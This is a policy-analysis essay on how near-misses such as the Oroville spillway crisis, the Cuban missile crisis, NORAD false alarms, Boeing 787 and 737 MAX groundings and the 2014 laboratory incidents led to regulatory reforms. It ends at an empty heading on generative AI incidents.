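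The emergency response and repairs at Oroville cost about $1.1 billion. Federal disaster aid covered a large share, and the public water agencies that buy from the State Water Project paid much of the rest, which they passed on to their customers. The Federal Emergency Management Agency at first refused to pay about $300 million because, it said, part of the main spillway had been defective before the storm, but it later approved most of that money on appeal.

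### Lower San Fernando and Toddbrook

California already had a law on inundation maps when the Oroville crisis began, and that law also followed a near-miss. On February 9, 1971, an earthquake near Los Angeles shook loose the upper part of the Lower San Fernando Dam. The top of the dam dropped about 30 feet, leaving roughly five feet of broken earth above the water. The reservoir was well below full that day, and water would have gone over the top if the level had been somewhat higher. About 80,000 people left the area while engineers drained the reservoir.

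The next year California required dam owners to produce inundation maps, but it left evacuation procedures optional. Under *CA Gov't Code Section 8589.5*, local agencies "may adopt" them for the areas at risk. SB 92 built on this system by making plans compulsory and requiring dam owners to write them.

In England, heavy rain in August 2019 broke up the concrete auxiliary spillway at Toddbrook Reservoir, above the town of Whaley Bridge. The water washed away part of the earth dam beneath the slabs. About 1,500 people spent almost a week away from home while crews pumped out water and a military helicopter dropped bags of stone into the hole. An independent review blamed poor design, made worse by intermittent maintenance. In 2021 the government ordered owners of large reservoirs to prepare emergency flood plans, using a power that Parliament had created years earlier but ministers had not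 put into effect.

### Whether evacuation can take the place of deaths

In a near-miss, an evacuation can create some of the political pressure that deaths create in a disaster. It shows how many people were at risk, and it leaves legislators with constituents who have experienced the danger themselves. Before the Oroville evacuation, FERC had looked into a written warning about the same hillside and decided not to require a concrete lining. Afterward, both the state and FERC adopted new rules.

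It is impossible to tell from Oroville alone whether the evacuation prompted the reforms, because the erosion happened at the same time. The damage showed that the claim about solid bedrock was false, and regulators would have had to respond to that even if nobody had lived downstream. The other two cases do not fully answer the question either. The 1971 earthquake killed more than 60 people elsewhere, which must have added to the demand for new laws. Toddbrook is a clearer example. Its evacuation was less than a hundredth the size of Oroville's but still led to a national requirement, so the number of people evacuated does not seem to be decisive.

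Evacuations may have more influence on the kind of rule that follows. All three were followed by requirements for flood maps or emergency plans, which would make the next evacuation safer but not strengthen a dam. These requirements cost little compared with rebuilding a spillway, and legislators can pass them before engineers agree on what went wrong.

Oroville's more expensive problem, the limited capacity of its emergency spillway, remained after evacuees returned home. DWR rebuilt the main chute, added a concrete apron below the emergency spillway and sank a wall into the hillside to stop erosion. Even so, FERC (2018) calculated that the emergency spillway's design capacity would fall short by 100,000 to 300,000 cubic feet per second in the largest flood that engineers consider possible. In 2022 FERC asked DWR how much water the spillway could safely carry. DWR proposed further studies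 of how easily the hillside would erode, according to Friends of the River's *Oroville PMF and Spillway Design Flood Memo* (2022).

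## The Cuban missile crisis, the hotline and the test ban

After a close call between two hostile powers, neither can fix much without the other's agreement, whereas California could change its dam laws alone. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had opened a direct line between their capitals and banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Diplomats had been discussing both reforms before the crisis, although people often credit the crisis with them.

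### Slow messages and events that neither leader controlled

In mid-October an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on October 22 and prepared to bomb and invade the island. On October 28 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

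Kennedy and Khrushchev had no quick way to reach each other. A message from Khrushchev went to his foreign ministry, then to the American embassy in Moscow for translation, then to the State Department and the White House, according to EBSCO's *Hotline Is Adopted Between the United States and the Soviet Union*. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* puts the delay at up to 12 hours. Maranzani's *In Case of Emergency* (2013) reports that one message from Khrushchev, about 3,000 words long, took even longer to process. Sometimes one side sent a new message before receiving an answer to its last one.

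Messages could also be confusing. Khrushchev first offered to withdraw the missiles in exchange for a promise not to invade Cuba. While Kennedy's advisers were still considering this offer, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter that also demanded the removal of the missiles in Turkey. For years, many people believed that Khrushchev's colleagues had written the second letter. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) reports that historians are now sure he wrote both. He added the demand about Turkey because he had decided he could get more.

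On October 27, three things happened that neither leader had ordered:

- An American U-2 on a routine air-sampling flight strayed into Soviet airspace.
- Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson, although Khrushchev had forbidden them to fire on these flights.
- American warships forced a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface. Its captain thought he was under attack and shouted that he would launch his nuclear torpedo. An officer carrying equipment happened to block the ladder, which gave a more senior officer time to calm him.

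Morgan thinks the submarine was not as close to firing as earlier accounts claimed, but he still considers the crisis a nuclear near-miss. Besides Anderson, several American airmen died in crashes on flights connected with the crisis.

Kennedy had told the military to be ready to attack on October 29 or 30. Soviet forces in Cuba had about 100 short-range nuclear warheads, and Morgan thinks they would probably have used some against an invasion. The Americans did not learn of these warheads until 1992, so when officials sought remedies in 1963, they underestimated how dangerous an invasion would have been. They did know how slow the messages had been, because they had waited for them.

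### The hotline

Proposals for a direct link dated from at least 1958. In March 1960 Jess Gorkin, editor of the Sunday magazine Parade, published an open letter to the American and Soviet leaders about accidental war, according to This Day in Quotes. A presidential task force recommended a hotline in 1961, but neither the military nor the State Department approved, according to Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60*.

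In April 1962 the United States included "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in its draft disarmament treaty. The Soviet Union added a similar clause to its own draft in July but would not agree to it separately from the rest of the treaty, according to a State Department history reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The proposal therefore depended on a plan for general disarmament that had little chance of success.

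On December 12, about six weeks after the crisis, the United States proposed the link again at the disarmament talks in Geneva, this time as a standalone measure. The Soviet Union accepted on April 5, 1963. After 19 meetings, the two delegations signed a memorandum on June 20, and the link opened on August 30. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) calls the memorandum the first arms control agreement between the two countries alone.

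The hotline linked teletype machines that printed messages, not the red telephones of popular imagination. A telegraph cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Americans wrote in English and Soviets in Russian, so each government translated what it received. At about 60 words a minute, a typical speed for teletypes of the time, Khrushchev's 3,000-word message would have taken 50 minutes to arrive.

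Both ends used a cipher machine made by a Norwegian company, with keys on punched paper tape, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024). A teletype represents each character as a row of five holes or blanks, written here as 1s and 0s. The machine combined each character with a random one from the key tape, changing a digit wherever the key had a 1:

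message 10110, key 01101, transmitted 11011

A machine with an identical tape repeated the step and recovered the original message. If the operators used each tape only once and kept it secret, nobody who tapped the cable could read the messages. The method was already well known, so neither government had to show the other its own secret ciphers.

The link had its first serious test in June 1967, when Israel was defeating Arab states that Moscow supported. Washington and Moscow exchanged 20 messages. According to the State Department history, the United States used the link to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet in the Mediterranean. But in Miller's account, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, threatened military action on June 10 and warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe". President Lyndon Johnson responded by ordering the fleet closer to Syria. The danger passed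 partly because Israel had by then captured the territory it wanted. Neither government had used the link in the tense weeks before the war.

Leaders can use a fast link to send threats as easily as explanations, and speed may not help if they need time to back down. Miller still thinks the hotline is worth having as insurance. Successive governments have kept it running since 1963, adding satellites in the 1970s, fax machines in the 1980s and email in 2008.

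The hotline would have solved only some of the problems of October 27. Kennedy could have used it to explain within an hour that the U-2 over Soviet territory had strayed there by mistake. But it would not have stopped Soviet officers in Cuba from shooting down Anderson, or calmed the captain of B-59.

### The test ban

Negotiations on a test ban began in 1958, and all three nuclear powers of the time suspended their tests while they talked. The main obstacle was verification. Instruments outside a country could detect explosions in the air, in space or under water. Underground tests were harder to identify because seismographs could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union regarded inspection as a cover for spying.

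The number of visits mattered, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a country has 100 unexplained tremors a year, that five are secret nuclear tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random. With three visits, the chance of reaching at least one test site is

1 − (95 × 94 × 93) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.14

With 20 visits, the chance of detection rises to about 68%. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but with only three visits a cheater would still have a good chance of escaping detection.

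The talks broke down in 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 over Soviet territory. The Soviet Union resumed testing the next year, and the United States followed. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed banning only tests in the atmosphere, which would need no inspectors. Moscow refused. On August 27, 1962, two months before the crisis, the American and British delegations in Geneva submitted two complete draft treaties, one banning all tests and providing for inspections, and the other banning only tests in the air, in space and under water. Moscow rejected both immediately.

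After the crisis, Khrushchev reopened the subject of a test ban. On December 19 he offered to allow two or three inspections a year, believing that an American negotiator had privately said this would be enough. The United States had recently asked for 20, and Kennedy thought the Senate would never accept only two or three. Talks in New York collapsed in January 1963. According to Goodby's *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, Khrushchev felt that the Americans had rebuffed his concession. Goodby worked on the negotiations at the agency, which Kennedy had set up in 1961 to give him independent advice on arms control.

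Macmillan revived the talks. In March he urged Kennedy to send envoys to Moscow, and after a month of argument in Washington the two leaders made the offer jointly. Khrushchev grudgingly accepted in May. In a speech at American University on June 10, Kennedy announced the talks and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either. On July 2 Khrushchev said for the first time that he would accept a limited ban without a pause in underground testing.

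Negotiations opened in Moscow on July 15. At the first meeting Khrushchev ruled out even one inspection, so the delegations turned to the limited treaty. They finished in ten days, working from the draft of the previous August.

The treaty still needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the American military chiefs had said in July that it was not in the national interest. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, by Kimball and Boese, says that Kennedy won the chiefs' support by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate approved the treaty on September 24 by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed.

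### How much the crisis caused

A comparison of the two governments' positions before and after the crisis helps to separate what changed from what was already in place.

| Issue | Just before the crisis | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Direct link between the leaders | Both governments had proposed one, but Moscow tied it to general disarmament | In operation |
| Ban on tests in the air, in space and under water | Moscow had rejected a Western draft | In force |
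| Inspections on Soviet territory | Moscow opposed them | Moscow had offered two or three a year, then withdrawn the offer |
| Underground tests | Allowed | Still allowed |

The evidence that the crisis led to reform is strongest for the hotline. The hotline addressed a communication problem that both leaders had just experienced, the American proposal followed within weeks, and the Soviet Union dropped the condition that had blocked agreement. No other event of those months explains the change nearly as well. But the idea predated the crisis, and agreement was also easier because a cable was cheap and did not require either side to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

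The test ban had several other causes, including protests against radioactive fallout, which had been growing since the 1950s. These protests help explain which tests the treaty banned. Its preamble, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* (1963), lists an end to radioactive contamination among its aims, and the treaty forbids underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Years of protest had not produced a treaty before the crisis, though the pressure may have been stronger by 1962, when the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests.

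The Soviet Union's quarrel with China, which was nearing its peak in the summer of 1963, fits the date of the treaty better. Goodby thinks the quarrel may have encouraged Khrushchev to choose an agreement with the West. In March, however, Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's chief adviser on Soviet affairs, had predicted that Khrushchev would be too preoccupied with China to take the talks seriously. The quarrel is hard to separate from the missile crisis as a cause, because China had attacked Khrushchev for backing down over Cuba.

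Leaving out underground tests removed the dispute over inspectors, and the treaty probably could not have succeeded otherwise. But this option had been available since September 1961, so it does not explain why Khrushchev agreed in July 1963.

The crisis probably did most to change Khrushchev's attitude. He had lost interest in a test ban after 1960, but less than two months after the crisis he was offering inspections. Goodby writes that most people consider the crisis the main reason. That first attempt failed within weeks, however, and it took Macmillan's persistence to start another. Goodby believes that without Macmillan and the arms control agency, Kennedy would probably have left the treaty for a second term, which he did not live to serve, as he was killed in November 1963. Goodby had reason to think well of his own agency, but the dates support his view that its work mattered. The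 negotiators could finish in ten days because the agency had written the text before the crisis, which fits Kingdon's idea of a remedy being ready when a policy window opens.

Nuclear testing continued after the crisis and the treaty. More than half of all nuclear tests to date have taken place underground since 1963. Governments completed a comprehensive ban only in 1996, and it has still not entered into force. Kimball and Boese argue that the limited treaty made a full ban harder to achieve, because it removed the most visible and objectionable part of the arms race and so reduced public pressure.

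### Collisions at sea and the agreement of 1972

American and Soviet warships regularly followed and harassed each other during the 1960s. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with two Soviet warships on successive days in the Sea of Japan. Nobody died. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past an American aircraft carrier in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed, killing its crew.

The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. The two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which their governments signed in Moscow in May 1972. The agreement requires ships to keep clear of each other's formations and use agreed signals when they manoeuvre close together. It bars crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. The two navies also agreed to exchange information about collisions and to meet every year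 to review how the rules were working.

The agreement came five years after the Walker collisions, while the hotline memorandum came less than eight months after the missile crisis. No single incident at sea was frightening enough to force a quick decision, but the incidents kept happening, and both navies risked losing ships and crews. Better relations also helped. The two countries signed the agreement during a summit where they also agreed to limit some of their nuclear weapons.

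Unlike the hotline, the agreement gave captains rules to follow before a confrontation reached their leaders. The annual meetings gave the navies a regular way to learn from new incidents.

### False alarms in the American warning system

Shortly before 9 a.m. on November 9, 1979, computers at three American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The attack was a simulation that had got into the live system. The three posts included the headquarters of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Nuclear missile crews received a preliminary warning.

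Another false alarm followed on June 3, 1980. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated it for the Armed Services Committee, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), traces it to a faulty computer chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

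At 2:26 a.m. the bomber command's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines, then more. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. Duty officers doubted the warning within minutes, because satellites and radars showed nothing and the numbers differed from one command post to another. Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while trying to find it, which set off a second alert. Kimball (2019) says a call reporting 2,200 missiles woke President Carter's national security adviser on June 3, though other accounts place the call in November 1979.

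The repairs were quick and specific:

- NORAD changed its test messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings.
- Staff at NORAD got a display of what their system was sending to other command posts, which they had previously been unable to see.
- New software checked that each message sent matched the one prepared.
- Bomber command's duty officers had to compare NORAD's warnings with data from the satellites and radars, under most conditions, before alerting crews.
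- NORAD set up a separate centre for testing software, at a cost of $16 million, so that simulations would stay out of the live system.

The test centre began work on September 29, 1980, less than 11 months after the first alarm. Approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months had taken less than two months. These changes were reforms to equipment and procedure, and unlike the hotline, they did not need a foreign government's consent.

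Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the country close to starting a nuclear war, because trained people had recognised the error and prevented any irreversible reaction. But they noted "an air of confusion" after staff had identified the data as false, and wondered how the same people would handle a real attack that began amid faulty signals. They recommended changes to how the Air Force managed the warning system and bought its computers, and defended the practice of sending bomber crews to their aircraft at the first sign of attack.

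The alarms led to prompt repairs of the faults that had caused them. Earlier advice had not brought such quick results, and the system's wider weaknesses lasted much longer. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) was the congressional auditors' fourth report on the system since 1978. The first had found that the military chiefs had made NORAD use standard computers unsuited to its work. In 1985 the auditors testified that incompatible computers were still in use and that false events had not stopped, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

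### The Norwegian rocket and the misplaced warheads

On January 25, 1995, Norway launched a scientific rocket to study the northern lights. It had notified Russia, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Specialists disagree about how close Russia came to retaliating.

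Over the next five years, the United States and Russia worked on a remedy. In 1998 their presidents agreed to share data on missile launches. At the end of 1999, officers from both countries watched for launches together in Colorado, in case computer errors at the start of the new year caused a false alarm. In June 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement to open a permanent joint centre in Moscow.

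The centre never opened, largely because the governments could not settle disputes over taxes and legal liability. Worsening relations later made cooperation even less likely. Supporters of the centre had a signed agreement and a successful trial, unlike the advocates of a hotline before 1962, but no official on either side cared enough to remove ordinary legal obstacles once the alarm had faded.

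In August 2007, a US Air Force crew in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. For about 36 hours, nobody noticed that the warheads were missing. There was little danger of a nuclear explosion, so the event was closer to a precursor than a near-miss. It showed that several checks in a row could fail, and that someone might have stolen or damaged the warheads before anyone looked for them.

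The press reported the flight within a week, and the Air Force removed several commanders. In 2008 the Pentagon discovered that it had also mistakenly sent parts for nuclear missiles to Taiwan. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, forced out the Air Force's civilian and military heads that June. The two errors, the press coverage and the dismissals led the Air Force to set up a single command for its nuclear bombers and land-based missiles in 2009.

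### Secrecy and blame

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied accidents and close calls like these in American nuclear forces. He found more dangerous incidents than he had expected and argued that the organisations responsible were poorly placed to learn from them. Close calls are often ambiguous, so officials can interpret them in ways that protect their reputations. People who make mistakes have reason not to report them. Secrecy also prevents units from sharing what they have learned with each other, or with outsiders who might question the official account.

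On the last morning of the missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was heading for Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came into view. Seventeen years later, NORAD again mistook a simulation for a real attack. Secrecy may have kept the lesson from spreading, since any engineers who had not heard of the earlier alarm could not have designed against a repetition. The resemblance between the two alarms does not prove this, however, because the equipment had changed completely.

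The later false alarms also support Sagan's argument. NORAD's spokesmen told the Senate investigators that faulty equipment produced false information perhaps two or three times a year, yet nobody had kept records of this before June 1980. After the 1979 alarm, Pentagon briefings blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape, an account that the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) calls a distortion. Lieutenant General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote that tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. According to Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012), the Pentagon was still withholding details of the alarms 31 years later, although the State Department had released many documents about them.

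Blame can also distort the everyday information that safety depends on. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of officers at a missile base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. The head of the Air Force attributed it partly to a climate of fear in which officers believed that anything less than a perfect score would harm their careers. Test scores from such a unit would be high whether or not its crews knew their work.

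Sagan's argument is less persuasive if it means that publicity always helps. News of the 1979 alarm and the 2007 flight leaked quickly, which probably helped bring about the changes that followed. But the annual meetings under the 1972 naval agreement took place largely out of public view, so officers could discuss dangerous manoeuvres without defending their country's honour in the newspapers. They had the facts and the authority to change how their ships operated. NORAD's staff also had the facts in 1979, but they could not replace the computers the military chiefs had told them to use.

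## Regulators with the power to stop work at once

Some officials can halt a dangerous activity within hours of a near-miss, using powers that a legislature gave them years earlier. Lawmakers usually need a remedy before they can write a rule, but these officials can forbid flights or withhold money first and leave the remedy for later. American officials did this after two battery failures on Boeing 787s in 2013, a series of laboratory mistakes in 2014 and the loss of a panel from a Boeing 737 in 2024.

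### The Boeing 787 battery fires

On January 7, 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. A lithium-ion battery was burning in an equipment bay. The 183 passengers and 11 crew had already left, but one firefighter had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). Four days later the FAA announced a review of the 787's critical systems but let the aircraft keep flying. On January 16 a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The FAA grounded U.S. 787s that day, and regulators in other countries did the same.

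Boeing had told the FAA to expect a battery cell to release gas about once in 10 million flight hours. The whole 787 fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the expected number of failures would have been

52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052

If the estimate had been correct, the chance of at least one failure would have been about 1 in 200, and the chance of two or more about 1 in 74,000 (0.0052² ÷ 2). The Boston fire, nine days before the grounding, was therefore strong evidence against the estimate on its own.

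The estimate was based on the record of about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design, none of which had failed. Boeing also relied on a single test from 2006, in which engineers drove a nail through one cell of a prototype battery. The neighbouring cells grew hotter but did not fail, so Boeing concluded that a short circuit inside one cell would not spread. In Boston, the failure spread to all eight cells. The NTSB found that the prototype differed from the final battery and that nobody had tested the battery under the worst conditions it could meet in service.

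The FAA used an emergency airworthiness directive, the kind of order it had drafted and then dropped after the DC-10 door accident in 1972. American agencies normally must publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it takes effect. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013) explains that the danger to passengers justified skipping that step. The directive required airlines to modify the battery system "before further flight", using a method approved by the agency's Seattle office.

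No such method existed. A columnist for AIN agreed that the grounding was necessary but argued that a directive without a remedy was the wrong legal tool, and that the FAA should have acted against the 787's type certificate, the agency's approval of the design. In the order that ended the grounding, the FAA acknowledged that it had "effectively grounded" the fleet because there was no design solution. The columnist's objection was mainly a legal one, since either tool would have kept the aircraft on the ground.

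Boeing said that its team spent more than 100,000 hours on planning and testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA approves fix for Boeing 787 battery*. The order requiring the new battery system took effect on April 26, 100 days after the grounding. It required three layers of protection:

- **Fewer cell failures:** electrical insulation around each cell, locking nuts on the terminals and a narrower range of operating voltage.
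- **No spread between cells:** more insulation between the cells, and vents to let hot gas out of the battery case.
- **No harm to the aircraft:** a sealed stainless-steel enclosure around the battery, with a titanium duct to carry smoke and gas outside.

The FAA put the cost at about $465,000 per aircraft. Only six American aircraft needed the work, though Boeing had delivered about 50 worldwide.

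Critics cited by Reinforced Plastics said that these measures might contain a fire but did not address its root cause. Investigators never found out what caused the short circuits. The Boston fire had destroyed the evidence, although the NTSB found that the battery maker's process could leave wrinkles and metal debris inside cells, and that either could cause a short circuit. The Japanese investigation of the second failure did not find the cause either, according to FlightGlobal.

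The criticism is accurate, but the steel enclosure is meant to protect the aircraft whatever the cause of a failure, like the vents the NTSB wanted for the DC-10. *B788, Boston MA USA, 2013* notes that the main battery of a parked Japan Airlines 787 failed in January 2014. One cell had leaked, but the failure did not spread, so in this one case the new design limited the damage.

A broader reform took much longer. In 2014 the NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers to overheat a single cell and prove that the battery installation could withstand it. An industry committee included the NTSB's recommendations in a revised standard for aircraft batteries, but the approving body rejected the first draft, according to FAA slides. The FAA later adopted the revised standard for approving rechargeable lithium batteries, and The Air Current reports that it now affects developers of electric aircraft.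 The 787 had been back in service for years by then, so no one was losing money from a grounding while the committee worked.

### The door plug on Alaska Airlines Flight 1282

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed through 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills the space for an emergency exit that an airline does not need. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, and the aircraft returned safely with all 177 people on board.

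The next day the FAA grounded MAX 9s until airlines had inspected their door plugs. The order affected 171 aircraft, and airlines finished nearly all the inspections by the end of January. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025), every inspected plug had its bolts in place.

The grounding was still reasonable, because nobody could have known this beforehand. But a check of the fleet could not explain how Boeing had delivered an aircraft with four bolts missing. The NTSB traced the fault to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington:

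1. Workers opened the plug so that others could repair rivets beside it. This meant taking out the bolts.
2. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have led to an inspection after the work. Nobody made one.
3. Someone closed the plug without the bolts. None of the workers on duty had experience of opening or closing one.
4. On later flights the plug crept upwards by fractions of an inch, until it came free over Oregon.

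The FAA had seen earlier signs of this failure. From 2018 to 2023, Boeing disclosed nine violations connected with the same removal rules, and FAA inspectors found seven more. The FAA accepted Boeing's plans to correct them, but the problems continued, and the agency's records system made repeat violations hard to spot. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision for the accident and named the FAA's weak oversight as a contributing cause. Homendy, the NTSB's chair, said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported.

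The FAA used its authority over Boeing's manufacturing approval to seek changes at the factory. In late January 2024 it capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month. It also sent more inspectors, audited the production line and required a plan to improve quality. Boeing and the FAA agreed on six measures of progress, including the hours spent redoing work on each aircraft and the number of unfinished jobs when an aircraft left the factory.

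Boeing could increase production only after FAA inspectors had reviewed its lines. Fortune (2025) reports that the agency allowed 42 aircraft a month in October 2025, and that output had fallen well below the cap in 2024. The cap therefore had little effect at first and constrained Boeing only when the company was ready to build faster. In May 2026 Boeing passed another review and began moving to 47 a month, as it announced in *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026).

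Reports differ on whether the cap still exists. AirInsight (2026) says the FAA lifted it in March 2026 and now judges Boeing by its performance, but the Miami Herald still described a regulatory ceiling in May. That month, an FAA spokesperson told AviationPros that inspectors had done extensive reviews before the agency supported the latest production increase. Boeing was evidently still seeking the FAA's agreement before raising production, whether or not the cap formally remained in place.

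Many of the lasting changes are to Boeing's own procedures. A new member of the door team must now do each task ten times under supervision, and an aircraft may not move along the line with important work unfinished unless managers have assessed the risk. Boeing also designed extra devices to hold the plug if the bolts are missing. It expected to fit them to new aircraft in 2026 and planned to issue an advisory service bulletin for those already flying.

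Boeing must have a formal safety management system by 2027 under a rule that Congress ordered after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Those crashes probably also affected how quickly the FAA acted in 2024, because critics had attacked it for grounding the MAX later than most other regulators in 2019. The 787 case is therefore better evidence that the FAA can act quickly without recent deaths to prompt it.

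### The laboratory incidents of 2014

In June 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta sent anthrax bacteria to less secure laboratories because they wrongly believed the bacteria were dead. Dozens of workers may have come into contact with them. On July 1 scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s, in a storage room on the Maryland campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Days later the CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with the far more dangerous H5N1 strain and sent it to another federal laboratory. Nobody fell ill in any of the three incidents.

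The CDC's director closed the anthrax and flu laboratories on July 11, about four weeks after staff discovered the anthrax mistake, and halted shipments from the agency's high-security laboratories. He could do this without a new law because he ran the laboratories.

On October 17, the White House and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ordered a broader pause, halting federal funding for certain gain-of-function studies, in which researchers give a virus new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or help them spread through the air between mammals, according to HHS. The government's power came from its control of grants, so it could refuse new funding, but it only asked scientists already doing such experiments to stop, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*.

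In the three incidents, staff had failed to kill, store or separate dangerous samples properly. None involved a gain-of-function experiment. The idea of a pause came from an earlier dispute over two research groups that had altered H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Akst writes in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that this work led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research after it made headlines in 2012. She also connects the 2014 pause to the mistakes at federal laboratories.

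Supporters of gain-of-function research say that it helps scientists judge which viruses could cause a pandemic and prepare for them. Opponents say that an altered virus could escape and cause one. The incidents strengthened the opponents' argument by showing that even leading laboratories make basic mistakes, and a mistake with a virus that spreads easily between people could be far worse than one with anthrax. But pausing these experiments did nothing to stop staff from mislabelling or misplacing ordinary samples.

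The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. Officials expected to finish in 2015, BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported, but the pause continued until December 2017. HHS then set up a panel to review, before funding, proposed experiments that might create more dangerous pandemic viruses. The panel saw only a handful of proposals and let almost all proceed unchanged, according to Reason (2025).

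A policy issued in 2024 and due to take effect on May 6, 2025, would have clarified which experiments needed extra review, but it left that decision to the agencies that funded them. The day before it took effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. His order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in the meantime. The White House approved the replacement on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

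The new policy bans federal funding for such research altogether and restricts some international projects. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that it also judges experiments by their possible consequences instead of relying on a short list of pathogens. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adds that some projects will need an independent assessment, which may answer the objection that funding agencies were judging their own work. The 2014 incidents contributed little to these changes. By 2025 the debate was mainly about whether the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people, had begun in a laboratory.

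### Conditions for restarting

| | Boeing 787 | 737 MAX 9 grounding | 737 MAX production cap | Virus research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Power used** | Airworthiness directive | Airworthiness directive | Boeing's approval to manufacture | Control of federal grants |
| **Time until the stop** | 9 days after the first fire; same day as the second failure | 1 day | About 3 weeks | About 4 months after the anthrax incident |
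| **Condition for restarting** | Install a redesigned battery system | Inspect the door plugs | Pass FAA reviews before each increase | Government adopts a new policy |
| **Length** | 100 days | Under 4 weeks for most aircraft | 21 months until the first increase | 3 years and 2 months |
| **What outlasted it** | Required enclosure; later, a stricter battery standard | Little beyond the inspections | Changes to Boeing's procedures | A review panel, since replaced |

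The MAX 9 grounding is the clearest case of a stop that ended once officials had dealt with the immediate fault. The FAA only required airlines to inspect the door plugs before the aircraft could fly again. The 787 grounding led to a more lasting change. Nobody knew what had caused the battery fires, so Boeing could not simply replace a faulty part and had to design a system that would protect the aircraft from any battery fire.

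A demanding condition does not guarantee a strong rule. The research pause had the most ambitious condition of the four, a new national policy, but it resulted in a panel that rarely intervened. One likely reason is that the pause held up scientists, while the officials who had to write the policy lost nothing by taking longer. Boeing, by contrast, could not deliver 787s until it had a remedy, so it had a strong reason to find one quickly.

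It also matters who decides whether the condition for resuming work has been met. The FAA decided for Boeing, whereas an AI company that voluntarily pauses its work can decide for itself when to resume. An outside regulator can also miss problems, and the FAA had originally approved the 787's battery. In March 2014 a joint FAA and Boeing team reported that the aircraft "was soundly designed". Eight months later the NTSB concluded that Boeing had failed to design against the worst effects of a short circuit and that the FAA had failed to notice.

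## Quick rules after generative AI incidents in 2024 and 2025

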